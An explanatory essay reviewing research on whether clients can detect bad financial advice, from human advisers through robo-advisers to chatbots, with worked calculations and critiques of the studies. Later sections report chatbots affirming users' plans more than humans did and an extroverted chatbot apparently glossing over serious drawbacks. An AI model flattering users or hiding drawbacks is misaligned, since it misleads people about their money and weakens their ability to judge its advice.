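After the first topic, both clients think there is about a 1 in 12 chance that the adviser is bad. By the end, the biased client thinks the chance is about 1 in 300, despite having learned nothing more. So it would take six pieces of clearly bad advice to make the biased client think the adviser is probably bad, compared with three for the rational client.

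Small differences in clients' initial belief in an adviser can become very large. If two biased clients start at 0.51 and 0.49 and hear the same four ambiguous recommendations, they end at about 0.99 and 0.01. In principle, a label that raises a client's starting belief by two or three percentage points could move it from below ½ to above ½. But the estimates put most clients well above ½ from the start, so for them the label would only make trust grow faster.

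#### Do real clients behave this way?

At the end of the first video experiment, participants compared the two advisers on qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. Some advisers had given good advice on the first and last topics, which were easy, and bad advice on the two hard topics in between. Agnew and colleagues found that participants rated these advisers as highly for trustworthiness, competence and professionalism as those who had given good advice on all four topics.

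The rational model also predicts this result, so it is not strong evidence for the biased model. A rational client who ignored the hard topics would have heard two pieces of clearly good advice from either adviser and nothing clearly bad.

The order of the advice is a better test. Suppose an adviser is right on an easy topic, covers two hard topics, and is then wrong on another easy topic. A rational client whose trust starts at ½ will finish at ½, because the clearly good and clearly bad advice cancel out in either order. A biased client will finish at 0.9 if the good advice comes first and at 0.1 if the bad advice does. Order did matter to the participants, who rated advisers who began with good advice on an easy topic as more trustworthy than those who began with bad advice on one, regardless of what followed.

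Agnew and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many participants in the second experiment behaved like each type of client. About 63% fitted the biased type, and impulsive people were more likely to fit it. A model with only rational clients fitted the data worse, including the responses of 100 participants left out of the estimation.

The 63% is still a rough figure. The researchers allowed for only two types, so they had to classify slightly biased people as one or the other. The two types also make similar choices, so they are hard to tell apart from only four choices per person. In the worked example, the rational client picks the favoured adviser 88.6% of the time on every ambiguous topic, while the biased client's rate rises from 88.6% to 92.1%.

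Agnew and colleagues also asked whether participants would pay a given fee, between $50 and $750, for an hour with each adviser. In the worked example, they calculate that both clients would pay $176 more for the favoured adviser than for the rival after the first topic. By the end, this premium has risen to $214 for the biased client and is unchanged for the rational client.

These amounts are doubtful. The increase works out to 22%, but the paper gives 18%. The paper's formula also multiplies by 100, because the researchers entered prices in hundreds of dollars, but $176 is the result without that step. Elsewhere, the paper puts the average premium for a preferred adviser at $1,722, with a plausible range of $189 to $4,639.

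More seriously, the example has the client's belief in the rival adviser fall from 0.755 to 0.098 after one piece of clearly bad advice, but the updating rule gives 0.507. At that level, the biased client would still lean slightly towards trusting the rival and would take the rival's ambiguous advice as good too, so the premium would shrink. The example therefore doesn't show that biased clients overpay for advisers they like, though they may well do so.

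#### Advice that contradicts the client

An adviser can contradict a client's own opinions about investing. Schoar and Sun studied this in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* with people from various employers in the Boston area. They sorted participants by whether they favoured active investing (picking shares and timing the market) or passive investing (holding cheap, diversified index funds). They then showed each person a randomly chosen video in which an actor recommended one of the two strategies, using a script that real advisers had helped to write.

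People gave lower ratings to advice that contradicted their existing views. Supporters of passive investing who watched the active video gave the lowest ratings. But contradictory advice also changed people's beliefs more than advice they already agreed with. Part of that difference is probably because someone who already favours index funds has less room to become keener on them. Even so, the advice influenced people who disliked it, so a low rating doesn't mean that the client will ignore the advice.

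People with high financial literacy rated the videos quite differently depending on the advice and their own views, and changed their beliefs only after the passive video, which gave the advice that most academic research supports. People with low literacy rated all the advice about the same, and both videos influenced them strongly. When participants later chose a portfolio for a chance to win $3,000, the active video strongly affected the less literate group's choices.

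The experiment therefore only partly supports the confirmation explanation. People do prefer advice they agree with, but those with low literacy seem persuadable in either direction. Their problem may be that they believe whichever adviser they heard last. But each participant saw only one video before the researchers measured beliefs, so the experiment cannot show how clients respond to an adviser they have grown attached to over years.

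### Why results rarely expose poor advice

ASIC asked clients for their opinions soon after they received the advice, before they could see how it turned out. Waiting would not have helped them judge it much better. ASIC and AFM point out that people make big financial decisions infrequently, which gives them few chances to learn, and that the benefits or harms may come only long afterwards. Investment returns also fluctuate by chance, which makes even an expensive mistake hard to see.

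Suppose an adviser's portfolio earns 1% a year less than a comparable one because of its costs. The difference between the two portfolios' returns also varies at random from year to year, with a standard deviation of 4%. Averaged over *T* years, this random variation shrinks to 4/√*T* per cent. By the usual rule of thumb, the cost stands out once it is at least twice that size:

1 ≥ 2 × 4/√*T*, so *T* ≥ (2 × 4/1)² = 64 years.

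A client who started at 30 would be 94 by then and would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the gap, because luck will have made it look larger than 1% for half of such clients and smaller for the other half. An 80% chance would take about 129 years.

Checking the account every month does not help the client detect the cost sooner. The client gets twelve times as many observations, but the cost per month is a twelfth as large, while the noise per month falls only by a factor of √12. These effects cancel, so detection still takes 64 years.

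In the meantime, many clients will get encouraging results. In any one year, about 40% of clients with the expensive portfolio would do better than they would have with the comparable one, and after ten years about 21% would still be ahead. A client who already likes the adviser could easily credit the adviser for the good years and blame the market for the bad ones, as the biased client does with ambiguous advice. The video experiments did not test this.

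How long a client takes to detect the loss depends heavily on what they compare. The saver with the expensive index fund loses 0.5% a year. If the two funds' returns otherwise differ at random by only about 0.1% a year, the extra cost stands out within the first year. But most savers will look only at whether their own balance went up. If share prices vary by 15% a year, the same calculation gives (2 × 15/0.5)² = 3,600 years. The saver therefore has to know to compare their fund with the cheaper one, and a saver who knew that would probably have bought the cheaper one.

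Someone with records from many clients can detect the cost of poor advice more easily than any one client can. If each client's luck were independent, one year of records from 64 clients would be enough to detect a 1% cost. But clients of the same adviser often hold similar investments that rise and fall together, so it would take more clients or a longer period.

### An AI adviser that is right whenever the client can check

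None of these studies involved AI. They can still help predict what will happen when a client uses a chatbot that is right about everything the client can check, such as what compound interest is or how much a 0.55% fee takes from $10,000 in a year, but is sometimes wrong about which fund to buy.

The calculation about noisy returns also applies to this client, since it doesn't depend on who recommended the portfolio. If anything, the client is worse off, because the developer will have replaced the model many times before 64 years have passed.

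People probably also carry trust over from easy topics to hard ones, and chatbots give them more opportunity to do it. Few people consult a financial adviser more than a few times a year, but someone can easily ask a chatbot hundreds of questions and find nothing wrong with the answers. In the model with *s* = 0.75, every clearly good answer triples the odds that the adviser is good. Tripling the odds is reasonable only if bad advisers get easy questions wrong much more often than good ones do.

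Chatbots that give good investment advice may answer checkable questions correctly only slightly more often than chatbots that give poor investment advice. Suppose the rates are 99% and 97%. Each correct answer should then multiply the odds that a chatbot's investment advice is good by only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Twenty correct answers in a row should raise a client's confidence in the advice from 50% to about 60%. A client who triples the odds after each correct answer would go from 50% to over 99% after five.

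Removing confirmation bias would not solve this problem. The rational client in the worked example also reaches 0.916 after one easy topic, and stays there as long as the adviser makes no mistake that the client can see. High trust may be justified, since a client who judges fund fees poorly does better to follow an adviser who is nearly always right. But the client can't tell from correct answers to easy questions whether this adviser is nearly always right about funds.

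All four topics in the video experiments were financial, so the experiments don't show whether clients trust a chatbot's investment advice more because it has given them good recipes and fixed their spreadsheets. They probably do, at least somewhat, since they are dealing with the same product under the same name.

The findings about surface signals are harder to apply to text chatbots, which have no age and no certificate on the wall. Fluent writing or a famous brand might have a similar effect, but the label experiments don't show that they do. The 86% and 81% from the shadow shopping study are also a poor guide to how people would judge chatbots, because those clients had met an adviser in person and paid for the advice, and people may be reluctant to admit that they chose badly.

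The ratings in the first video experiment suggest one way better chatbots could be harder to oversee. Agnew and colleagues found that participants penalised advisers much more for bad advice on easy topics than on hard ones. A chatbot that gets simple sums wrong therefore gives users a reason to doubt its investment advice too. Once developers fix those errors, users lose that warning, whether or not the investment advice has improved.

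## How investors respond to robo-advisers

The advisers in the video experiments and the shadow shopping studies were human, and clients judged them partly on their age, titles and conversation. A robo-adviser has none of these, so clients might pay more attention to the advice itself. Economists have account records for thousands of robo-advised clients, and psychologists have asked people to choose between algorithms and human managers. But most of this research measures whether people accept automated advice, and very little of it tests whether they accept good advice more readily than bad.

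### What the software does and where a client can step in

Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, describe how Wealthfront worked in 2015, when it was the largest standalone robo-adviser in the United States:

1. The client fills in a questionnaire about age, income, liquid assets and some hypothetical investment decisions.
2. The software converts the answers into one of 20 risk scores, from 0.5 to 10.
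3. Each score corresponds to one model portfolio, which divides the money among ten exchange-traded funds (index funds that trade like shares). Older and less wealthy clients get fewer shares and more bonds.
4. The software buys the funds and rebalances the portfolio when markets move.

Suppose the model portfolio for a client with $10,000 is 60% shares and 40% bonds. If shares rise by 20% and bonds stay flat, the client has $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares now make up 64% of the portfolio. The software sells $480 of shares and buys bonds to get back to 60%.

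A client can respond to a robo-adviser by joining or declining, overriding the portfolio, or withdrawing the money. Wealthfront's clients had almost no way to override the portfolio, because the software chose it and traded it for them. A client who wanted more shares would have had to answer the questionnaire differently. Other services, such as the one D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied in 2019, only make recommendations, which the client can ignore.

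It is unclear how much clients can learn about how a robo-adviser works. Reher and Sokolinski describe robo-advisers as following a transparent algorithm, but *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that most rely on proprietary scoring models that clients cannot inspect. It adds that firms may design the opening questionnaire to sell premium services. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a client can see which funds they own but not why the software gave them a risk score of 7 instead of 5. Most clients also wouldn't know which score was right.

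### Who joins

Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012), in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, worked with a large German brokerage that offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. A commercial portfolio optimiser generated the advice, and the brokerage earned no commission on it. Only about 5% of the customers accepted.

*Good Financial Advice* (2011), the researchers' summary of the study, reports that customers who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated. Customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept, although they had more to gain.

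The customers who declined had not seen the advice, so they can't have been reacting to its quality. The offer came by email, followed by a phone call if they did not respond, just as a sales pitch would. Refusing sales pitches is a reasonable habit for someone who can't tell which ones are honest, but in this case it led them to turn down good advice.

Another possible reason for declining a robo-adviser is "algorithm aversion", which Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, define as avoiding algorithms even when they observably outperform people. Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, looked for a broader reluctance in five online experiments with 3,828 participants. Overall, participants modestly preferred human investment managers, by 0.39 standard deviations.

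That average combines two kinds of experiment. In the first three experiments, participants rated whether a human fund manager or an algorithm should be allowed to exclude certain companies from a portfolio, or in one case to invest more in them. Most of the companies were in morally controversial industries. Participants preferred the human by 0.25 to 0.81 standard deviations. These ratings measure whether people think an algorithm has the right to make such decisions, not whether its advice is good.

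In the fourth experiment, 705 people chose between an algorithm and a group of knowledgeable humans to forecast share prices, and earned a bonus if they picked the more accurate one. They chose the algorithm 52% of the time, so there was no sign of aversion to it. In the fifth experiment, the researchers told 743 people that the two performed about equally well overall, and 57% chose the humans. That preference was harmless, since neither option was better on average.

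Germann and Merkle also found no algorithm aversion when young adults chose whether to tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns but had no strong preference about whether the manager or the algorithm earned them. These experiments suggest that people object to algorithms in principle more than they avoid them when money is at stake.

Practical obstacles can matter more than attitudes in determining whether people use a robo-adviser. In July 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski found that the share of its new clients with $1,000 to $42,000 in liquid assets then rose from about 15% to 31%. Before the cut, over half of the clients in this group had opened their accounts with exactly $5,000. People with less than $1,000 still did not join.

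The advice was the same before and after the cut, so better advice can't explain the increase. The new clients may still have had good reasons to join. Reher and Sokolinski found that Wealthfront's portfolios were much better diversified than those that similar investors had built for themselves, and had an expected return 2 percentage points higher. They estimate that joining was worth 0.8% of a new client's lifetime consumption. An economic model in which people join only for the better portfolio reproduces the increase well.

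These clients may have joined because they could tell that the product was good, but a trusted brand or a friend's recommendation could also have persuaded them. To find out whether they could detect quality, researchers would also have to offer similar people a bad robo-adviser and see how many joined.

### Who follows the advice, and who gains

*Good Financial Advice* reports that most of the German customers who accepted the free advice followed none of the recommendations, which would have cut German shares from 52% of the average portfolio to 31%. More than a third acted against the advice by buying securities that were not recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep. Some of these trades may have been unrelated to the advice, since the customers were already replacing about 70% of their portfolios every year. The list of recommendations was long, and following all of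 it would have meant replacing about 75% of the average portfolio.

Customers who followed the advice had more efficient portfolios, with less risk for the same expected return. Those who ignored it would have gained more by following it. Performance improved most for the least sophisticated investors, who were less likely to accept the offer.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Rossi and Utkus (2024) that found a similar pattern. Robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted performance, and investors whose portfolios had been less diversified gained more. A client's gain therefore seems to depend mainly on how poor their old portfolio was. A client with a poor portfolio may also be worse at judging a new one.

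Delegation avoids this problem. Reher and Sokolinski point out that Wealthfront's clients get the same result regardless of their sophistication or willingness to follow advice, because they don't have to do anything. In effect, the service removes the client's veto, which helps clients who would misuse it, provided the software is usually right and someone else makes sure it stays right.

Choi and colleagues studied clients who can reject the advice they receive. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products and offered a bonus that depended on simulated returns. After choosing a portfolio, each participant saw one of two portfolios from an unnamed AI system and could revise their choice. GPT-4 Turbo had generated an aggressive portfolio, with 60% in high-risk products, and GPT-4o had generated a conservative one, with 20%, from the same product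 information.

About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. On average, they moved about halfway. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations, so the model that produced the advice considerably affected how much risk people took.

Neither recommendation was clearly better, so the experiment doesn't directly measure whether participants could detect worse advice. The aggressive portfolio had a slightly lower Sharpe ratio (expected return above the safe rate, divided by volatility), but it has the higher ratio if the products' returns are assumed to be somewhat correlated. The researchers also asked participants to compare their original portfolios with the AI's. About 27% thought their own had both a higher expected return and lower risk. Only 3% were right, or 6% if returns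 are assumed to be correlated.

Participants who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better than the recommended one moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. This looks like overconfidence leading people to reject advice, but participants were asked which portfolio was better only after they had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice. People whose original portfolios were less efficient than the recommendation made bigger changes, as they should have, but did not end up significantly closer to it.

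Choi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's. The weight people gave the algorithm depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own forecast. People seem to compromise with an adviser largely out of habit, which gives a poor adviser nearly as much influence as a good one.

### Who leaves

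Clients who can't judge a robo-adviser's advice might still leave after a bad result. A bad result is weak evidence of bad advice, though, because markets fluctuate so much that even an excellent robo-adviser will often look wrong. *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors* makes this point and cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people tolerated occasional errors less from an algorithm than from an expert or themselves. If investors behave this way, they will abandon good robo-advisers too soon.

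*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) describes an online experiment that tracked people's willingness to adopt investment advice over several days. Adoption began at about 56% for a human adviser and 58% for an algorithm that gave no explanation. By day 7, the algorithm was about 16 percentage points ahead. The advice then failed, and adoption fell to 56% for the human and 54% for the algorithm.

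The algorithm therefore lost about 18 points more than the human did, probably because it had gained more trust beforehand rather than because participants punished it more harshly. Both ended up roughly where they began, which suggests that one visible failure cancelled whatever trust each adviser had built up. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and may be more comfortable with technology than most investors.

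Real clients rarely left in the short run. Reher and Sokolinski found that 98% of Wealthfront's new clients kept their accounts open during the study and 71% deposited more money. But the records end less than eight months after the minimum fell, so they provide some evidence about whether clients were merely trying the service out, but almost none about whether they would leave a bad one. In the earlier example, a client needed 64 years of returns to notice a cost of 1% a year.

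Clients may also leave a good robo-adviser, or stay with a poor human one, for reasons unrelated to the portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research by Greig and colleagues (2025) on the soft skills and emotional support that clients value in human advisers. A human adviser who talks a frightened client out of selling in a crash is useful, but the same relationship could also keep the client paying high fees.

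### An experiment with sound and unsound suggestions

To test whether people can detect bad advice, researchers have to give some of them bad advice. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment that did this with 7,771 Canadian adults. The Commission, which regulates investment firms in Ontario, ran the experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company.

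Participants had a hypothetical $20,000 to divide among shares, fixed income (mainly bonds) and cash. They answered three questions about their age, attitude to risk and investment horizon, and were classified as growth, balanced or conservative investors. They then got a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. Some suggestions followed accepted principles for that type of investor, while others clearly violated them. For conservative investors, for example, the sound suggestion put 20% in shares and the unsound one put 75%. Participants could invest the money however they liked.

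In the first wave of the experiment, participants followed the unsound suggestions more closely than the sound ones, deviating from them 14.5% less. The researchers attributed this to the share held in cash. The sound suggestions put 5% in cash, while the unsound ones put in 20%, which was far above the professional norm but about what participants wanted to hold anyway.

About three months later, the researchers ran a second wave with new unsound suggestions, which also put 5% in cash. They added a group that got no suggestion. This time participants deviated 74% less from the sound suggestions than from the unsound ones. (The data on sound suggestions still came from the first wave.)

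The 74% figure does not by itself show that people can detect unsound advice, because someone with fairly sensible preferences who ignored every suggestion would also end up closer to the sound ones. Among growth investors who received no suggestions, the average portfolio was 83% closer to the sound suggestion than to the unsound one, measured by the Commission's sum of squared differences. With suggestions, the figure was 86%. For balanced investors it was 70% with or without suggestions, and for conservative investors it was 19% without them and 25% with them.

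A more informative measure is how far each suggestion moved people from what they would otherwise have chosen. The last column of the table shows how far the average portfolio moved towards the suggestion, as a share of the original distance between them, counting all three types of asset. These shares are calculated from the Commission's published averages, using the formula that Choi and colleagues applied to individual investors.

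| Investor type | Suggestion | Shares suggested | Shares chosen with no suggestion | Shares chosen with suggestion | Distance moved towards suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Sound | 80% | 57% | 63% | 26% |
| Growth | Unsound | 15% | 57% | 50% | 18% |
| Balanced | Sound | 60% | 41% | 47% | 26% |
| Balanced | Unsound | 20% | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| Conservative | Sound | 20% | 35% | 28% | 28% |
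| Conservative | Unsound | 75% | 35% | 45% | 24% |

On average, participants moved about 27% of the way towards sound suggestions and 22% of the way towards unsound ones, so they discounted unsound advice slightly, if at all. Rounding in the published averages could shift these figures by a few points. People may also give less weight to any suggestion far from their own view, and the least influential suggestion, 15% in shares for growth investors, was the furthest from what people chose on their own.

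The unsound advice led conservative investors to put an extra $2,000 of their $20,000 into shares. A typical conservative investor might be over 60 and need the money within five years, which leaves little time to recover from a fall in the market.

It made little difference whether the suggestion came from a human or an AI. Participants deviated 3.5% less from the AI tool's suggestions than from the human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They deviated 8.9% less from the suggestions of a human using the AI tool than from those of the human alone, but the *p*-value of 0.037 was above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to account for making several comparisons. The researchers also did not find that participants judged the soundness of suggestions better with one source than with another.

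Participants reported slightly less trust in unsound suggestions from the AI tool, or from the human using it, than in sound suggestions from the human alone. The largest difference was 2.8%, and people followed unsound suggestions about equally whatever the source. Some participants may have felt a little uneasy about the AI's unsound advice without acting on that unease.

The money was hypothetical, and nobody had an existing relationship with Alex or Kai. The researchers expect that real clients would follow human advisers more closely than their participants did. Some people might also examine a suggestion more carefully with $20,000 of their own at stake. But the unsound suggestions contradicted the investor type participants had just been shown, and a robo-adviser's mistakes will often be less obvious than that.

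### Reluctance and detection

Clients in the German brokerage study often refused good advice. Because the study offered everyone good advice, it does not show whether clients would have refused bad advice even more often, which would suggest that they could detect bad advice and were not just reluctant to take advice in general.

Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them good, to each of two clients who refuse recommendations regardless of quality. The first refuses 95% and so follows 45 good recommendations and five bad ones. The second refuses 5% and follows 855 good ones and 95 bad ones. One in ten of the recommendations each client follows is bad, the same proportion as among all 1,000, so both clients have a *d′* of 0.

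Making people less averse to algorithms therefore doesn't make them better overseers. It helps clients when the advice is good, as it seems to have been at Wealthfront, and harms them when the advice is bad. The same applies to putting a human beside the AI. If the 8.9% difference in the Ontario Securities Commission's experiment is real, people follow advice from a human with an AI tool more closely than advice from a human alone, and the researchers found no sign that they did so only when the advice was sound.

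## How lay users judge advice from chatbots

Participants in the Ontario experiment saw a finished suggestion and could not ask questions about it. A chatbot asks what the client wants, answers follow-up questions and has a recognisable tone, so clients have more to judge it by. Most studies of chatbot advice measure only users' opinions of it, but a few also compare users' choices with a right answer.

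In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university and analysed data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. The chatbot spent about five minutes asking about the investor's preferences and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Participants then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

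The researchers measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho). For four stocks without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 10,

where *d* is the difference between the user's rank and the expert's rank for each stock. Identical rankings score 1, swapping two neighbouring stocks gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. Random rankings average 0.

In one half of the study, 29 people each tried two versions of the chatbot. Both versions asked about preferences, but only one used the answers when discussing the stocks. Average agreement with the expert was 0.31 with the personalised version and 0.11 with the other.

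Users rated the version that ignored their answers about the same as the version that used them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the two scored 5.76 and 5.72 for understanding users' needs. The personalised version scored significantly higher on only one of seven questions, the one about whether it provided the necessary financial knowledge. Users may have made up for the missing information themselves, since someone who wants dividends can ask whether a stock pays them, but they apparently didn't notice that they had to.

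Agreement averaged 0.48 when the personalised chatbot had recorded more than half of the investor's preferences correctly, and −0.23 when it had not. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that misunderstands its users steers them towards the wrong stocks. That may be true, but the averages imply that only about seven people were in the second group. The average agreement for seven random rankings would have a standard error of about 0.22, so −0.23 is hard to distinguish from the result of no guidance.

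The users in the two groups probably differed too. The researchers saw some participants confuse growth stocks (companies expected to expand quickly) with value stocks (companies that look cheap). Someone who makes this mistake will misinform the chatbot and may also rank the stocks badly whatever it replies. The comparison between 0.48 and 0.11 has the same problem, because the 0.48 excludes people whom the chatbot misunderstood and the 0.11 includes everyone.

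### Do users prefer a worse adviser?

The other 31 people compared two personalised chatbots, one extroverted and agreeable, the other conscientious, reserved and more anxious. Users were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7), but their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26). Takayanagi and colleagues describe this as a preference for an adviser that gave worse advice.

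The preference looks real, because its *p*-value of 0.005 stays below 0.05 after correcting for the seven questions users answered. The evidence that users trusted the extroverted version more is weaker. Over all users, the difference in emotional trust was small and not significant. It was significant only among the roughly 17 people whom both versions had understood, and it would not be significant there after the same correction.

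The difference in agreement could easily be chance. The paper reports no significance test for it, but the formula for random rankings allows a rough one. Agreement for a random ranking of four stocks has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average over 31 rankings has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.15. The observed difference of 0.14 is slightly less than one standard error, and two equally good chatbots would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The overall difference between 0.31 and 0.11 in the personalisation study is about 1.3 standard errors, and the researchers did not mark it as significant.

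Agreement also measures how users ranked stocks after the conversation, not what the chatbot wrote. A user who was bored or misread sound advice could still rank the stocks badly. The researchers found that the extroverted chatbot used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and their reading of the conversations suggested that it skipped over serious drawbacks. It is plausible that its advice was worse, but an expert would have to grade the conversations to establish that. Users preferred the more cheerful adviser, and the study found no sign that it helped them choose better.

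### The same advice in different styles

Researchers can separate style from substance by writing the same recommendation in several ways. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) and *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describe an experiment that did this with 285 American adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant wrote advice on eight financial problems, such as paying off a credit card. The researchers then rewrote each answer by hand in the style of a certified financial planner and in the style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a wrong one, and some saw none.

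Participants rated the planner style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. They thought the planner style was less likely to mislead or cause financial harm, although its recommendation was the same. When participants compared all three styles, 47.4% ranked the planner style first, 29.1% the forum style and 23.5% the AI style.

Labels mattered less than style. The planner style kept its advantage without a label, and correct labels added little to it. Wrong labels had some effect, though. Participants rated the overall quality of the AI-style text 0.47 standard deviations higher when it carried an expert's label than when it didn't. Only 7% of participants said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

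Preferring the planner style may be reasonable. Clear writing helps a client act on advice correctly, and the planner versions benefited from a human rewriting a machine's draft. The versions also differed somewhat in content. Independent readers found potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the forum versions.

Nobody in the style experiment received bad advice, so it cannot show how often people detect it, but it does suggest how much style could interfere with detection. In the trial by Agnew and colleagues, bad advice on fund fees aroused more suspicion than good advice, by about 0.7 standard deviations. In the style experiment, the planner style lowered ratings of how misleading the advice was by 0.30. If these two scales are comparable, which is a guess, presenting a bad recommendation on fees in planner style and a good one in AI style would shrink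 the gap to about 0.4. The share of clients choosing the good one would then fall from about 70% to just over 60%.

Style influenced these participants even though they were better informed than most clients, averaging 2.66 correct answers out of three on the "Big Three" financial literacy questions.

### Trusting an adviser without following it

Ratings of advice are easy to collect, but a client's savings depend on what the client does. Maier, Wong and colleagues measured both ratings and behaviour in an experiment on charitable giving (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026). Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

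People rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The results are still compatible with a moderate effect, in which the chatbot reduced donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

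The donations were similar partly because the advice was similar. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked the chatbot directly what to do, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it seems to have adapted to its users. It also affirmed users' plans more often than the human advisers did, and training on users' approval may strengthen this tendency.

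People trusted the AI more in this experiment but liked its writing less in the one on styles, perhaps because the two experiments compared it with different alternatives. The experiment on styles used text in the style of a professional planner, whereas this one used a stranger who wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. Some of the extra trust may have been a fair judgment of which adviser had contributed more to the conversation.

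The donation experiment shows that trust ratings can rise without changing behaviour. Schoar and Sun, by contrast, found investors who disliked the advice in a video but changed their beliefs anyway. The donation experiment is also weak evidence that clients will resist a chatbot's financial advice. Splitting a prize with a charity has no correct answer, and most people have some idea of how generous they want to be. A saver choosing between funds often has no such starting point and may be easier to persuade.

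### Faults that one client cannot see

A client can try to judge the recommendation they receive, but some faults lie in how recommendations differ between clients, and each client sees only their own.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) looked for one such fault. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, investment horizon, risk tolerance and several other characteristics. The characteristics varied almost independently, so that their effects could be told apart. Ross and Lo then asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. They fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each portfolio from the client's characteristics, and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction.

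The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight on how much GPT-4o recommended putting in shares. The figure was 55% for the newer GPT-5.4, and 54% and 69% for two smaller versions of that model. Income had little influence in most of the models. Age and investment horizon mattered somewhat more, but much less than risk tolerance.

Two clients might both describe themselves as aggressive investors, although one is 30 and saving for retirement and the other is 68 and needs the money in four years. If a chatbot recommends 85% shares to both, it could give the older client a fluent explanation that mentions their age even though the portfolio doesn't account for it. The older client couldn't tell from the answer that a 30-year-old got the same recommendation.

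It is debatable how serious this is. In simple versions of portfolio theory, a person's appetite for risk should decide how they split their money between shares and safer assets. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a wider range of models and regarded it as broadly appropriate. But legal standards for suitable advice also require an adviser to consider how much risk a client can afford. A single answer about risk tolerance is also unreliable, because people tend to overstate their tolerance when markets have been rising. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for each client, but they argue that it should depend on more than one characteristic.

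Better explanations may even make the problem harder to notice. When the researchers made GPT-5.4 search the web before answering, its portfolios became more alike across clients. Yet two other AI models usually rated the explanations as more specific and more thorough, and rarely as less relevant to the client. A human client might well have been more satisfied, even though the portfolio was less personal.

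Unequal treatment is hard to see for the same reason. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice depended partly on the client's stated gender, but that labels for race made essentially no difference. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study in which advice did vary by race, as well as by gender and chatbot, though no single piece of advice was necessarily wrong.

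In principle, a client could test a chatbot by asking the same question again with a different age or gender. The difficulty is that chatbots also vary their answers at random. Suppose that the recommended share of stocks varies with a standard deviation of σ when someone repeats the same question, and that changing one detail shifts the average by δ. If the client asks each version *n* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the shift to be twice that size, the client needs

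*n* = 8(σ/δ)².

If σ is 5 percentage points and changing the age shifts the recommendation by 5 points, the client must ask each version eight times to detect the shift. Detecting a 1-point difference between men and women takes 200 repetitions of each version. A researcher can automate those 400 questions fairly easily, but few clients would ask even the 16 needed for the age comparison.

### When chatbot advice helps

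Clients may still be better off with chatbots, since the choices people make on their own are often poor. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, nearly everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many real people of all ages reported having saved little.

In these simulations, people follow the advice completely every year. Real clients would probably gain less, because people tend to compromise with an adviser, as the South Korean pension savers did. The simulations also compare the chatbot's advice with what people do now, so they do not show whether the chatbot is better than a good human adviser.

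Chatbots can also correct beliefs that lead to bad decisions. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with ten common financial misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants then discussed the one they agreed with most with GPT-4o, which was instructed to change their minds and given arguments from finance professors. In the first of three experiments, agreement fell by about 30 points more for misconceptions than for neutral opinions that participants held equally strongly. The effect persisted ten days later.

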